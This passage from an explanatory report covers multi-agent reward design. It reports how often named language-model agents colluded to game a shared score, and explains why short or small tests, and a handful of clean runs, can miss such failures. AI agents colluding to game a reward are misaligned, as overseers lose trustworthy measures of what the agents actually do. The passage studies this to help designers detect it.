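The study also provides evidence on whether more capable agents game a score more, as Pan and colleagues found for single agents. Among ten models without the special training, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks, 91.5 per cent, and colluded in 82.0 per cent of episodes. But Gemma 4 31B solved 86.0 per cent and colluded in only 14.0 per cent. The correlation between tasks solved and collusion across all ten is about 0.46 (calculated from the published figures). This is consistent with the earlier result, but ten models are too few to confirm it.

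### How much a clean test rules out

The untrained Qwen agents first colluded between the second and sixth episodes, so a one-episode test would have missed it. A small version of the task can also leave out the agent that causes the problem. If a capture needs two hunters, the difference reward appears to work in a two-hunter test and falls to zero only when a third hunter joins.

Detecting rare failures takes many runs. After training, none of the ten test interactions in *PROVE* settled into lasting collusion. If the true rate of such failures is $q$, the chance of seeing none in ten independent runs is $(1-q)^{10}$. This is still 5 per cent when $q$ is about 26 per cent, so ten runs without a failure can't rule out a fairly common one. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, a designer would need 299 independent runs without a failure.

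A second measure also becomes less trustworthy once the designer uses it to choose a rule, because the chosen rule may have scored well partly by luck, as with the shaping programs for Overcooked. Testing the chosen rule just once, under new conditions, gives a fairer estimate.

More runs won't reveal a problem that none of the measures capture. In the motorway task, a designer who tracked only the speed of moving traffic would see an improvement in every run, however long the cars on the slip road had to wait.
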